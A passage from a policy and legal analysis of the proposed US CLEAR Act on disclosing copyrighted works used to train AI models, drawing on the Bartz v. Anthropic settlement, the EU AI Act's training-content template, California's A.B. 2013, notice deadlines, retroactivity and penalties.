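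Alsup gave the lawyers until 1 September to file a list of works, Publishers Weekly reported in *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025). A searchable version was online by 2 October (Somers, 2025, *Anthropic Settlement Website Launches Searchable Database of Works, Claims Portal*), only eleven weeks after Alsup certified the class.

Critics had expected serious errors. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) cited evidence from Anthropic's own expert that users of Library Genesis had posted about one error for every 400 books, which would mean some 17,500 misidentified books among seven million. The true number may be higher, since users probably did not report every mistake, but removing duplicates and checking ISBNs against commercial databases would have caught some. *Frequently Asked Questions about the Anthropic/AI Settlement*, from the science fiction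 writers' association SFWA, encouraged claimants to correct mistakes in the list, since the pirate sites' data might be incomplete.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before legal fees and costs. By 16 April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, 91.3% of the list, and had withdrawn 1,802. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July, overruling objections from several Italian publishers and others who wanted the settlement to cover more works. The first payments, about $2,203 per work, went out in the week of 23 November (Faisal, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, 2026). Anthropic's stock market listing that month made its last $450 million due within 30 days (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026).

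The high claim rate suggests that most entries pointed to real books with owners who recognized them. It doesn't measure how many eligible books the lawyers missed. Missing one did little harm in this case because owners of unlisted books kept the right to sue Anthropic separately. Under the CLEAR Act, however, a developer that missed a registered book would risk a penalty.

The lawyers could also leave out books that were registered late or had no identifying number. The CLEAR Act has no five-year limit and does not require an ISBN, so a developer with the same files would have to look for those books too. In their *Proposed Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the class's lawyers described matching by author or title alone as "difficult, costly, and prone to error." They were defending the limits of their own list, but the judge's refusal to include Books3 supports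 their claim.

The case is also an imperfect precedent for a disclosure law. Anthropic told the court that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If so, the CLEAR Act would not have required it to list these books in the notices for those models. The authors learned which files Anthropic held because their lawsuit let them demand its records.

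### Why books are easier than images or web pages

Books suit this kind of matching because most commercially published ones have an ISBN, a title page and an entry in a commercial database. A large share of the books in the *Bartz* files also belonged on the list, which makes false entries less of a problem. The table shows how the same imaginary program, which finds everything it should and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, would perform on the web example and on the 1.5 million English-language works in *Bartz*.

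| | Web dataset (invented) | English-language works in *Bartz* |
|---|---|---|
| Items to check | 1 billion | 1.5 million |
| Items that belong on the list | 1 million | 482,460 |
| False entries | About 10 million | About 10,000 |
| Share of the list that is right | 9% | 98% |

Photographs lack nearly all of these advantages. They have no widely used equivalent of the ISBN, and websites often strip out the photographer's name when someone uploads a picture. People also crop, resize and recolor copies. Even if the developer knows who the photographer is, the record for a group registration may list the pictures only by file name. A web page may have text by several people using invented names, hardly any of whom will have registered it. Music is somewhere in between. Record labels give each recording a standard code, but registration records need not include it.

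The Copyright Office could make images and recordings easier to match by publishing fingerprints of deposit copies. These fingerprints are codes computed from how a picture looks or a recording sounds, and they stay nearly the same when someone resizes the picture or compresses the file. A developer could compare its own files with the codes without seeing the deposits. About 90% of recent applications came with electronic copies, according to Perlmutter, so the Office already has much of the material it would need for new registrations. It would need money and probably new rules, and it could not fingerprint older works whose deposits it has thrown away.

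## How detailed a notice must be

The CLEAR Act would require a notice to include "a sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work in the training dataset" and would leave its form and content to the Register of Copyrights. Depending on the Register's rules, a notice for the same dataset could be one page long or list several million works.

### "Summary" and "each work"

Summarizing a collection means leaving most of it out, which conflicts with the requirement to cover each work. The phrase is also odd when applied to a single work. A summary of a novel is normally an account of its plot, which is no use to a novelist who wants to know whether the developer used her book. The sponsors presumably meant a short entry that identifies the work, though the bill has no wording to that effect.

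"Sufficiently" is just as open to interpretation, because the bill doesn't say what purpose the detail must serve. The novelist can learn from a title and an author's name that a developer used her book, but not whether the use was lawful, which may depend on how the developer got the copy.

### Four levels of detail

Suppose a developer trains a recipe-writing model on 1 million documents. Most are pages the developer copied from 3,000 websites, and the rest are ebooks. Maria Okafor registered the copyright for her cookbook, *Winter Soups*, in 2015, and the dataset contains two copies of it. One came from her publisher under a license and the other from a pirate library. The table shows how the developer could describe this dataset at four levels of detail.

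| Level | Entry in the notice | What Okafor learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | "1 million English documents about food, some under copyright" | The model learned from writing like hers | Whether her book was included |
| Sources | The names of 3,000 websites, her publisher's archive and the pirate library | Where the developer could have found her book | Whether it used her book |
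| Works | "*Winter Soups*, Maria Okafor", with the registration number | The developer used her book | Where it got the book, and whether it had a license |
| Copies | "Copy 1: publisher's archive, licensed, 2024. Copy 2: pirate library, unlicensed, 2023" | One copy was licensed and the other was not | How much the book affected the model |

A dataset-level notice takes little effort to write but gives copyright owners almost no information, because nearly any large collection of web pages contains copyrighted material.

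A list of sources helps anyone who controls a whole source, such as a newspaper with its own website. It helps photographers and songwriters much less, because their work mostly appears on other people's sites. The developer knows which sites it copied, so a list of sources, unlike a list of works, doesn't require error-prone matching of millions of files to registration records. It also helps people who have never registered anything, since a blogger can recognize the address of her own blog.

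Most copyright owners want to know whether their work is in a training dataset, and a list of works would tell them. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out the least information that would serve each purpose of a disclosure law. They concluded that copyright owners need a way to check for a particular work, and that general descriptions are too vague to be useful. A complete, searchable list would meet that need for owners who had registered their works.

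The details of each copy matter most in court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that training was fair use but keeping a pirated library was not, so Okafor's legal position could depend on where the second copy came from. These details would also prevent false alarms, since an author who finds her book on a list may not know that her publisher sold a license.

The bill's wording suggests that a notice must list individual works. The word "each" is hard to satisfy with anything less, and the owner of a particular work, who can sue over a missing notice, would struggle to use that right if notices only described datasets. A separate clause covers the dataset as a whole and requires its web address if it is public. Some owners could then search the dataset themselves, although few novelists can download and search several terabytes of text.

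The Register has power over the content of notices but probably could not replace the list of works with a list of websites. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes for themselves but respect discretion that Congress has clearly given to an agency. That discretion covers what an entry contains, but not whether "each" work must have one. It is less certain that the Register could require the source and license of each copy. A developer could object that these are facts about its own file and not a summary of the work. A copyright owner could answer that an entry without them is not "sufficiently detailed".

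### The European template

The European Union has already had to interpret nearly the same wording. Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Providers must use a form that the European Commission issued on 24 July 2025.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) rejects a list of works on the ground that details of specific works would go beyond a "summary". It relies on the preamble to the EU AI Act, which calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed. This reading would give an American developer only weak support for a vaguer notice, because the CLEAR Act's duty concerns each work rather than training content in general, and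 the bill has no similar preamble.

The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model, lists the languages and types of material in the data, and selects a range for the data's size. The ranges are very broad. For text, the largest is anything over 10 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The second part covers the sources of the data, and the template requires much more detail for some kinds of source than for others. In the third, the provider describes how it respected owners' opt-outs from data mining and how it removed illegal content.

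| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link if there is one, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from owners | Whether it has such licenses, and for which types of material |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it crawled | The crawler's name, purpose and behavior, the dates, the kinds of site, and a list of the most important domains |
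| Its users | Whether it used their data, and from which products |
| Output of other AI models | The names of models on the market, and some information about others |
| Anything else | A description in words |

The rule on domains is the most specific. A domain is a website's basic address, such as example.com. The provider must rank the domains by how much material it took from each and list the top 10%. A provider that used 20 million domains would have to list 2 million. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

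Ranking by size favors owners with large websites. A photographer with 40 pictures on her own site would probably fall outside the top tenth. The Commission recommends that providers tell owners on request whether they used an unlisted domain, but providers may refuse.

The rule also applies only to pages that the provider, or someone working for it, collected. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The template treats this archive as a public dataset, so a provider can disclose its use of billions of pages by naming and linking to the archive, without listing any domains.

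In some ways the template is better designed than the CLEAR Act. Under the template, a company that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added, but it must also name the original model and link to that model's summary if there is one. The CLEAR Act has no such requirement. The template also requires a version number and links to earlier versions, and providers that keep training a model must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially. The CLEAR Act has no provision for updates. The template also makes clear that providers need not give details of documents that a chatbot looks up when answering a question, while the CLEAR Act's definitions leave open whether a notice must cover them.

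The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not delay the start of enforcement for training summaries, Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.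 The requests covered copyright compliance and security, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### California's A.B. 2013

California's A.B. 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, is less demanding. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post "a high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The summary must cover twelve items:

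- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a general range
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they contain personal information
- whether they contain aggregate consumer information
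- how the developer cleaned or modified the data
- when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Only the fifth item mentions copyright, and a developer can satisfy it with a single sentence. The law doesn't require a list of works or domains.

The bill originally imposed a stronger duty on developers. Shen and colleagues traced its passage and found that opponents objected to its technical demands, vague terms and effect on trade secrets. Lawmakers responded by replacing "a description" with "a high-level summary", and later allowed ranges instead of exact numbers. These changes reduced the burden on developers but removed much of the information a copyright owner could have used.

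Enforcement of A.B. 2013 is also weak. The law names no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general can probably sue under the state's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A copyright owner suing under that law would have to show a financial loss from the failure to disclose, not from the training itself, and could not collect penalties. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has challenged A.B. 2013 in federal court.

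### What developers have published

OpenAI's short California statement lists the company's sources as "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", and material from users, human trainers and AI models. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, acknowledging that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic published the most detailed document of the three and tried to cover every required item, but Shen and colleagues concluded that none of them was specific enough to protect copyright owners.

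Large developers were slow to follow the European rule. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that, for models released after the duty began, OpenAI, Google and Mistral gave only brief descriptions of the data, far less than the template requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission could start enforcing the duty.

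A later filing shows how a developer can complete the form and still reveal little. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out in September, a month after enforcement began. It names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't give the version. The template requires a list of domains, but OpenAI gave categories, including "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The form has "yes" and "no" boxes for whether the company has licensing agreements with copyright owners. OpenAI added and ticked an "Other" box, explaining that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to archives.

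The filing discloses that OpenAI collected web data from about March 2013 to May 2026, that it trained the model on users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, and that its crawler is designed to obey sites' instructions not to collect pages for training. A website owner could use the crawler's name to block future collection. But Okafor could not learn from the filing whether OpenAI had used her book, and a newspaper could not learn whether its site was among the main sources.

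### How researchers graded the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade the European summaries using 242 checks, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether a description was clear. They scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more weight to the important ones. They then calculated a score for transparency, meaning how fully and clearly the provider had completed the form, and one for usefulness, meaning how easily people could find, understand and act on the information.

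In January 2026 the researchers could find only four summaries, plus a similar document for Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labeled a summary. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public project, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about the training data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

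The scores measure how well a provider completed the form, not how much an owner could learn from it. The AI developer Bria got 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness, but it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. An illustrator whose agency had licensed her pictures to Bria would not find them in the summary. The grading was also not fully independent, since one researcher scored each summary and another then checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements.

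The number of summaries rose quickly around the start of enforcement, but most were poor. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, updated the results on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most of the 38 summaries it had graded got about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled, even though the template explicitly requires a list. Most of those using Common Crawl had not stated which version they used, so copyright owners can't check which pages it contains.

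By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. It gave 27 of the 64 a D+ or lower for usefulness, including all six from OpenAI and all eight from Anthropic. Google's two got a C. The French company Pleias got an A+ on both measures for two small models. The lab also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but for which it could find none.

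*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), an international comparison, gives a similar picture. The average score of major AI developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from the index adding new measures and companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index also predates enforcement in Europe and the start of California's law, so it is better evidence of voluntary disclosure than of either law's effects.

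### Making "sufficiently detailed" specific

The European experience suggests that the Register should define "sufficiently detailed" in a rule rather than leave developers to interpret it. Where the template let providers answer in their own words, the largest mostly answered in generalities. Precise instructions alone did not solve the problem either, since the template requires the top 10% of domains and OpenAI answered with categories.

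Developers have a good reason to be vague. As Shen and colleagues point out, an honest disclosure can expose a developer to a copyright lawsuit that costs far more than the penalty for a poor one. The incentive to be vague would be stronger under the CLEAR Act, because a list of works is much better evidence than a list of websites. The high marks for Pleias and Apertus show that a developer can complete the European form properly, but both projects emphasize openness about their data, so their marks don't show that a company with a secret dataset and several lawsuits would do the same.

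A workable rule would require a spreadsheet with one row per work and fixed columns: title, author, registration number, whether the dataset has all or part of the work, where the developer got it, and whether the developer had a license. The filing system could reject any row without a registration number. The rule could also say that a notice without the required columns doesn't count, so that a copyright owner could sue as if the developer had filed nothing. Otherwise, a developer could file a page of generalities and argue that it had met its duty.

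These columns would not guarantee accurate entries. An outsider can rarely tell from a finished model exactly what its training data contained, and the bill doesn't require anyone to audit notices. American food labels, which Shen and colleagues use as a comparison, have a discouraging history. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Federal regulators later stopped this kind of testing. The Register could at least require developers to keep the records behind each notice, so that a court could check them. A developer might dispute, however, whether rules on "form, content, and filing procedures" can require this.

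Congress could remove most of the doubt by replacing "a sufficiently detailed summary of" in the bill with "information sufficient to identify" and listing the minimum contents of an entry. It could also require developers to list the main websites they used. This would help owners of unregistered work, and it would take developers little work because they wouldn't have to search copyright records. The Register probably could not add the website requirement without Congress, since the bill's summary requirement extends only to registered works.

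### The public database

The public database of notices is one of the CLEAR Act's advantages over the European and Californian laws, which leave publication to the developers. The researchers in Dublin had to search company websites, model pages and technical reports for summaries, and found some almost by accident. Blankvoort and colleagues recommended that the AI Office host all the summaries in one place.

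The database's usefulness would depend on the format of the notices. The bill requires the database to contain notices, but not to be searchable by work. If developers filed scanned documents, Okafor might have to open thousands of them. If they filed spreadsheets with registration numbers, she could search for hers once and see every model whose developer had reported *Winter Soups*. Storage would not be a problem, because a list of 1 million works at 200 characters per entry takes up only about 200 megabytes.

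The database would hold descriptions of works, not the works or datasets themselves. A developer with a public dataset must give the dataset's address when filing but need not keep it online, so the link could later stop working. The bill also has no procedure for correcting a notice, so an owner whose book was wrongly listed, or listed under someone else's name, would depend on the Register's rules to provide one.

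The Copyright Office would have to run all this with a small staff and aging computers. In fiscal 2026 it had 445 full-time employees, not counting its licensing division, compared with almost 600 in the late 1970s. Its basic budget is less than $100 million a year. Perlmutter told senators in May that the Office's online registration system was almost 20 years old, and that its plan to speed up the replacement was at risk without additional money in fiscal 2028. The Library of Congress's technology office leads the technical work, so building the notice database could take people and money away from the new registration system. The bill's only funding is the penalty money, which would arrive long after the Office had to build the database.

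But handling the notices would be less work than registration. If one new model in ten on Hugging Face needed a notice, the Office would receive roughly 91,000 a year from that site, less than a quarter of the number of claims it registers. Staff must examine each claim, but the bill would only require them to publish each notice. The Office also has experience with similar work, since it already runs a directory of the agents whom internet companies appoint to receive copyright complaints. After Congress created a small-claims tribunal for copyright in 2020, the Office built the tribunal's website and case system, hired staff and issued more than a dozen regulations by the deadline.

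The Copyright Office could probably run a database that accepts standard files and checks them automatically. Its staff could not check by hand whether a list of a million works was accurate, so a rule that depended on such checks would fail. The form of the notice matters as much to the Office as to copyright owners, because staff would have to process by hand any filing that a program could not read.

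### Who would write the rule

The Register would have 180 days from the Act's effective date to issue the rules, or about a year from enactment. This schedule is tight but realistic. The European Commission took almost a year from the start of its public consultation to the final template, and received more than 430 responses. The Copyright Office could expect more responses, since its 2023 inquiry on AI and copyright drew over 10,000 comments.

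It is less clear who the Register would be. CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* reports that on 30 June 2026 the Court let Shira Perlmutter stay in the post while she challenges President Trump's attempt to dismiss her. In October the administration again urged a federal appeals court to let it remove her during the case, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

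The Librarian of Congress now appoints the Register, who heads the Copyright Office, but Congress may also change that. On 8 June the House passed, by unrecorded voice vote, H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, sponsored by the Virginia Republican Morgan Griffith. The bill would let Congress choose the Librarian but give the president control over the choice of Register, according to Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026). Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) argued in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* that the bill is much more than the technical reorganization its supporters describe. The bill still needs the Senate's approval before this Congress ends.

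Presidential control of the Register would make the CLEAR Act's vague wording riskier for copyright owners. A Register who shared the current White House's view that training is fair use could decide that a title and a name were sufficient detail. A later president's Register could then demand the source and license of every copy, and developers would have to rebuild their records. There is still a reasonable case for presidential control, since an official who writes binding rules for a large industry should answer to someone voters can remove. Copyright owners and developers would both be safer if Congress wrote the minimum contents of a notice into the Act itself.

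## When notices fall due, and how the bill reaches existing models

Under the CLEAR Act, the deadline for a model's notice depends on whether the model is first used or released before the effective date. If it is, the notice is due within 30 days after the Register issues regulations. Otherwise, it is due at least 30 days before the developer uses the model commercially, even internally, or releases it to anyone, even free of charge.

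### What starts the clock for a new model

Laboratories will often use a model internally before releasing it to the public. If a laboratory's engineers start writing company software with a new model on 1 May, and the laboratory sells access from 1 September, the notice is due by 1 April, five months before the public can use the model. Checking a model for errors is probably not commercial use, but the bill doesn't say where testing ends and commercial use begins.

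A laboratory that gives an outside tester a copy of a model before launch has released the model to a third party, so it must file its notice 30 days before it hands over the copy. If the tester can only send the model questions over the internet, it is less clear that the laboratory has released the model.

The deadline also limits late changes to the training data, because a developer that adds registered works in the last month before launch should already have reported them. The European Commission requires a summary only by the day the model goes on the market. The extra 30 days in the American bill would let copyright owners see the list before launch, but the bill gives them no power to stop it if the developer has filed properly.

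### A worked calendar

The current bill lapses in January 2027, but suppose the next Congress passes an identical one and it becomes law on 1 March 2027.

| Date | Event | Days after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Enactment | 0 |
| 28 August 2027 | The Act takes effect | 180 |
| 24 February 2028 | Last day for the Register to issue regulations | 360 |
| 25 March 2028 | Last day to file for older models, if the Register takes the full time | 390 |

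If the Register issued the regulations on the day the Act took effect, notices for older models would be due by 27 September 2027. If the Register missed the February deadline, those notices would also be due later, because the bill has no fallback date.

Under the bill, the 180 days for regulations run from the effective date. Snell & Wilmer count them from enactment, which would make notices for older models due by 27 September 2027 at the latest. Relying on the firm's count would only make a developer file early, but it might lead a copyright owner to sue almost six months too soon.

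### Deadlines that arrive too early

The sponsors fixed the 2024 bill's timing problem for older models but left new models with a similar one. For example, a developer planning a release on 1 December 2027 must file by 1 November, almost four months before the Register's deadline for issuing regulations. There might be no form or filing system by then. The developer would have to guess what counts as a "sufficiently detailed summary" and might have to file again once the rules came out. If the Register takes the full time, this problem affects every model first released between 28 August 2027 and 24 March 2028.

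For any of these models released before 27 September, the filing deadline falls before the Act takes effect. A developer that releases a model on 28 August, for example, should have filed by 29 July. A court would probably refuse to penalize a developer for not filing in July under a law that took effect in August, but the bill sets no other due date.

Releasing the model one day earlier, on 27 August, would put it in the older group and move the deadline from 29 July 2027 to as late as 25 March 2028. Gaining up to 240 days would give developers with a nearly finished model good reason to rush it out. Congress could fix all of this by making no notice due until some period after the regulations appear.

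### Research models and updates

A university that trains a model in 2028 and keeps it for noncommercial research has a general duty to file a notice but no deadline, because the deadline for new models depends on commercial use or release.

The provision for older models omits the word "commercially" and covers any model "first used or released" before the effective date. Read literally, the bill would require a notice for a private research model from 2026 but set no deadline for an identical one from 2028. A company could also test a model privately on 20 August 2027, release it in October, and claim that it belonged to the older group. A court could avoid both results by reading "used" as "used commercially" throughout, which is probably what the sponsors meant.

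It is less clear when an updated model needs a new notice. The bill defines a model as a combination of code and numerical values, and any further training changes the values. Read literally, this definition makes every retrained version a new model, so a developer that released one each week would have to file a notice each week, a month before each release. If a model instead means a product sold under one name, a developer could train it on a million novels in 2029 and report none of them. Schiff's 2024 bill expressly required a notice when a dataset was significantly updated, which would have helped, but the sponsors dropped that test.

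If an updated version counts as new, a company that retrains its 2025 model and releases the result in October 2027 would lose the later deadline. It would have to report the 2025 data as well as the additions, since it used both to train the model, and do so before any reporting form existed.

A sensible rule would require a new notice only when an update involves registered works that the developer hasn't already reported. The European template is close to this, and also lets one summary cover several versions if the content would be identical. The Register could adopt the same format but probably couldn't change when a notice is due, because the bill sets the deadlines.

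### Whether the bill is retroactive

Senator Adam Schiff's office described the bill as applying "retroactively" to models already available to consumers. The bill would require developers to file notices about works they used in past training, but it would not penalize the training itself. For example, a company that trained a model on novels in 2023 could have to file a notice in 2028, and would face a penalty only if it failed to file.

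The Supreme Court's main test for retroactive laws comes from *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). A coworker had sexually harassed Barbara Landgraf in the 1980s. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which allowed damages in such cases for the first time. The Court held that she could not claim them because Congress had not clearly said that the new remedy applied to earlier conduct.

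Under the test in Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion, a court first follows any express statement by Congress about which events the law covers. If there is none, the court asks whether applying the law to earlier events would take away rights people had at the time, increase their liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to "transactions already completed". If it would do any of these, the court presumes that Congress did not intend the law to cover those events.

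The CLEAR Act passes the first step of the Landgraf test for older models still in use because it expressly sets a deadline for models first used or released before the effective date. Landgraf had much weaker textual support, since the 1991 Act said only that it would take effect upon enactment, and she had to argue from two narrow exceptions. A developer could object that the CLEAR Act's clause sets when to file rather than who must file, but a deadline for older models would be pointless if nobody had to file for them.

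Without that clause, the bill would probably count as retroactive under the test, because it creates a new duty to report on completed transactions, such as training that ended in 2023. The sponsors can therefore fairly call it retroactive in *Landgraf*'s sense, even though the penalty is for a later failure to file and does not increase liability for the training itself. The bill's other main remedy, an order to stop using a work until the developer files, is not retroactive, because Stevens treated injunctions as governing future conduct.

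The Constitution also limits retroactive laws, even when Congress writes them clearly. The ban on ex post facto laws covers only penal laws, and courts have upheld some retroactive civil penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Legislation*. A retroactive civil law violates due process only if it is "particularly harsh and oppressive" or "arbitrary and irrational". Courts also consider how far back the law reaches. A federal appeals court upheld a law that reached back seven years, but the Supreme Court struck down a tax on a transaction made 12 years earlier. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled for a company that had stopped mining coal in 1965 and faced a bill for millions of dollars under a 1992 law on miners' benefits.

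The CLEAR Act sets no limit on how far back it applies. A general challenge to its retroactive reach would probably still fail, because filing a report is a much lighter burden than paying for miners' benefits decades later. A developer would have a better case if a court penalized it for not reporting data it had lawfully destroyed before the Act existed.

### Models no longer in use

The clause on older models doesn't explicitly require that a model still be available, so an author could argue that OpenAI must file a notice for GPT-3.5 because it released the model before the effective date. In a letter to a federal court, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it released GPT-3.5 in 2022, that ChatGPT no longer offered it by early 2023, and that it was the last OpenAI model trained on books from Library Genesis, a pirate library.

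OpenAI could reply that the duty falls on a person who "uses" a dataset, in the present tense, and that it stopped using this one years ago. The Supreme Court relied on tense in *Carr v. United States* when it held that a criminal law about a sex offender who "travels" between states did not cover travel before the law took effect. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Federal Sex Offender Registration Act (SORNA)* (2010) reproduces the Court's passage on tense.

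*Carr* is weaker support in a civil case, and the CLEAR Act's deadline for older models shows that at least some past training counts. But the bill doesn't clearly extend the duty to a model that nobody offers or uses any more, so under *Landgraf*'s presumption its developer would probably owe no notice. The sponsors' description is consistent with this, since it refers to models already available. An author whose book was used only to train a withdrawn model would then find no record of it in the database. Congress could settle the point by naming a date and covering every model in use on or after it.

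### When the records are gone

Even a developer that clearly must file may no longer know what was in its data. In 2018, for example, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, and the company made them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI deleted both datasets in mid-2022, according to *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2026). It later recovered versions of them and gave these to the authors suing it, who contend that these versions are incomplete. One employee's original download is still missing, and OpenAI told the court that it either didn't keep the files at the time or didn't move them to its new systems.

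This loss seems unusual for OpenAI. According to ArcaMax, Judge Ona Wang wrote that the company said these were the only training datasets it had ever deleted. Stein later set aside her order over attorney-client privilege, a separate question. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in January 2025 another federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a complete dataset used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had objected that this would be burdensome and insecure, and had offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, so it still had the data and could sort it by length.

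However, OpenAI is a large company defending many lawsuits, so it has to preserve relevant evidence. Its record-keeping is a poor guide to that of a student who fine-tuned a model in 2023 and has since replaced the computer.

Developers also have legal reasons to delete old data. After the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* ruled against keeping a pirated library, Anthropic agreed in the settlement to destroy the original files it had torrented (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). OpenAI complained that some of the lawyers who had accused Anthropic of hoarding pirated books had also accused OpenAI of deleting them.

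A developer can satisfy both demands by deleting the books and keeping a list of their titles, authors and sources, which would probably be enough for a notice. If the developer used a public collection, it may be able to rebuild the list from someone else's copy. Snell & Wilmer already advise developers to track and log all their training materials, which is good advice for future models but doesn't help with existing models if the developer never made a list.

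Under the European rules, a provider of an older model that cannot supply some of the information despite its best efforts, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, may leave it out if it identifies and justifies the gap. The CLEAR Act has no such exception. It also allows only 30 days from the regulations, while Europe allows two years for older models. The *Bartz* works list took eleven weeks, even though most of those books had catalog data. Developers could start matching works when the bill became law, but they wouldn't know the required format until the regulations were final. A deadline one year after the regulations would be more realistic.

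An excuse for missing records would need a limit, or developers could destroy records to qualify. In the example calendar, almost 13 months pass between enactment and the last filing date for older models, and the bill doesn't forbid deleting a dataset during that time. A developer that deleted one would still have to file, but it would be much harder to prove that its notice had left out a work. Existing law may not prevent such deletion. OpenAI argued that it had no duty to preserve its book datasets in 2022 because legal uncertainty alone does not create one, and a developer that nobody had sued or threatened to sue could make the same argument in 2027. Congress could require developers to keep their training records from the day of enactment and excuse only those who had lost them earlier.

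## Lawsuits and penalties for failing to file

A developer that misses its filing deadline under the CLEAR Act pays nothing unless a copyright owner sues. The enforcement clause in the bill before the U.S. Congress lets the owner of a registered work sue if the developer used the work "without submitting the notice required". Nobody else can sue, including the Copyright Office.

### What an owner can ask a court for

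The court may impose a civil penalty of at least $5,000 "for each instance" in which the developer failed to file, but the money goes to the Copyright Office. The owner receives no damages and can get only legal fees and an order that the developer stop using the work until it files. The annual cap of $2.5 million applies to the penalties but not to orders or legal fees.

The $5,000 per instance is a minimum, although Snell & Wilmer and IPWatchdog both give it as the penalty. A judge could impose $100,000, or the full $2.5 million, for one missing notice, and the bill lists no factors for choosing the amount. The $2.5 million limit is annual, not overall as IPWatchdog describes it, so a developer that lost cases in four different years could owe $10 million.

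All the remedies are optional, so a judge could find a violation and impose no penalty. The rule on legal fees favors copyright owners. In an ordinary copyright suit, a court can award fees to whichever side wins, but under the CLEAR Act a developer that defeats a weak claim still pays its own lawyers.

The bill doesn't define "owner". Authors often transfer their copyrights to publishers in return for royalties, and copyright law still lets them sue for infringement as "beneficial" owners. The class in *Bartz v. Anthropic* included "beneficial or legal copyright owners", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The CLEAR Act has no similar wording and does not amend the copyright statute, so a court might let only the publisher sue. The author would then depend on the publisher to sue, and the publisher may have a licensing deal with the same developer.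 Collecting societies such as ASCAP, which generally license songs without owning them, probably couldn't sue either.

### What counts as an "instance"

The penalty applies to each instance in which a developer "failed to submit the required notice", and one notice covers all the registered works in a dataset. On this reading, a developer that trained a model on 2 million registered works and filed nothing would face a minimum penalty of $5,000 for a single failure.

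An owner would argue that every unreported work is a separate instance. The right to sue belongs to the owner of a particular work, and the order to stop covers only that work, so the penalty might also apply per work. The bill's history gives this argument some support. IPWatchdog's *Schiff Introduces Bill to Mandate Disclosure of Copyrighted Content* (2024) reported the $5,000 minimum in the 2024 bill. The sponsors of the 2026 bill added both "for each instance" and the annual cap, which suggests they expected penalties to add up. At $5,000 per notice, 500 missing notices would reach the cap.

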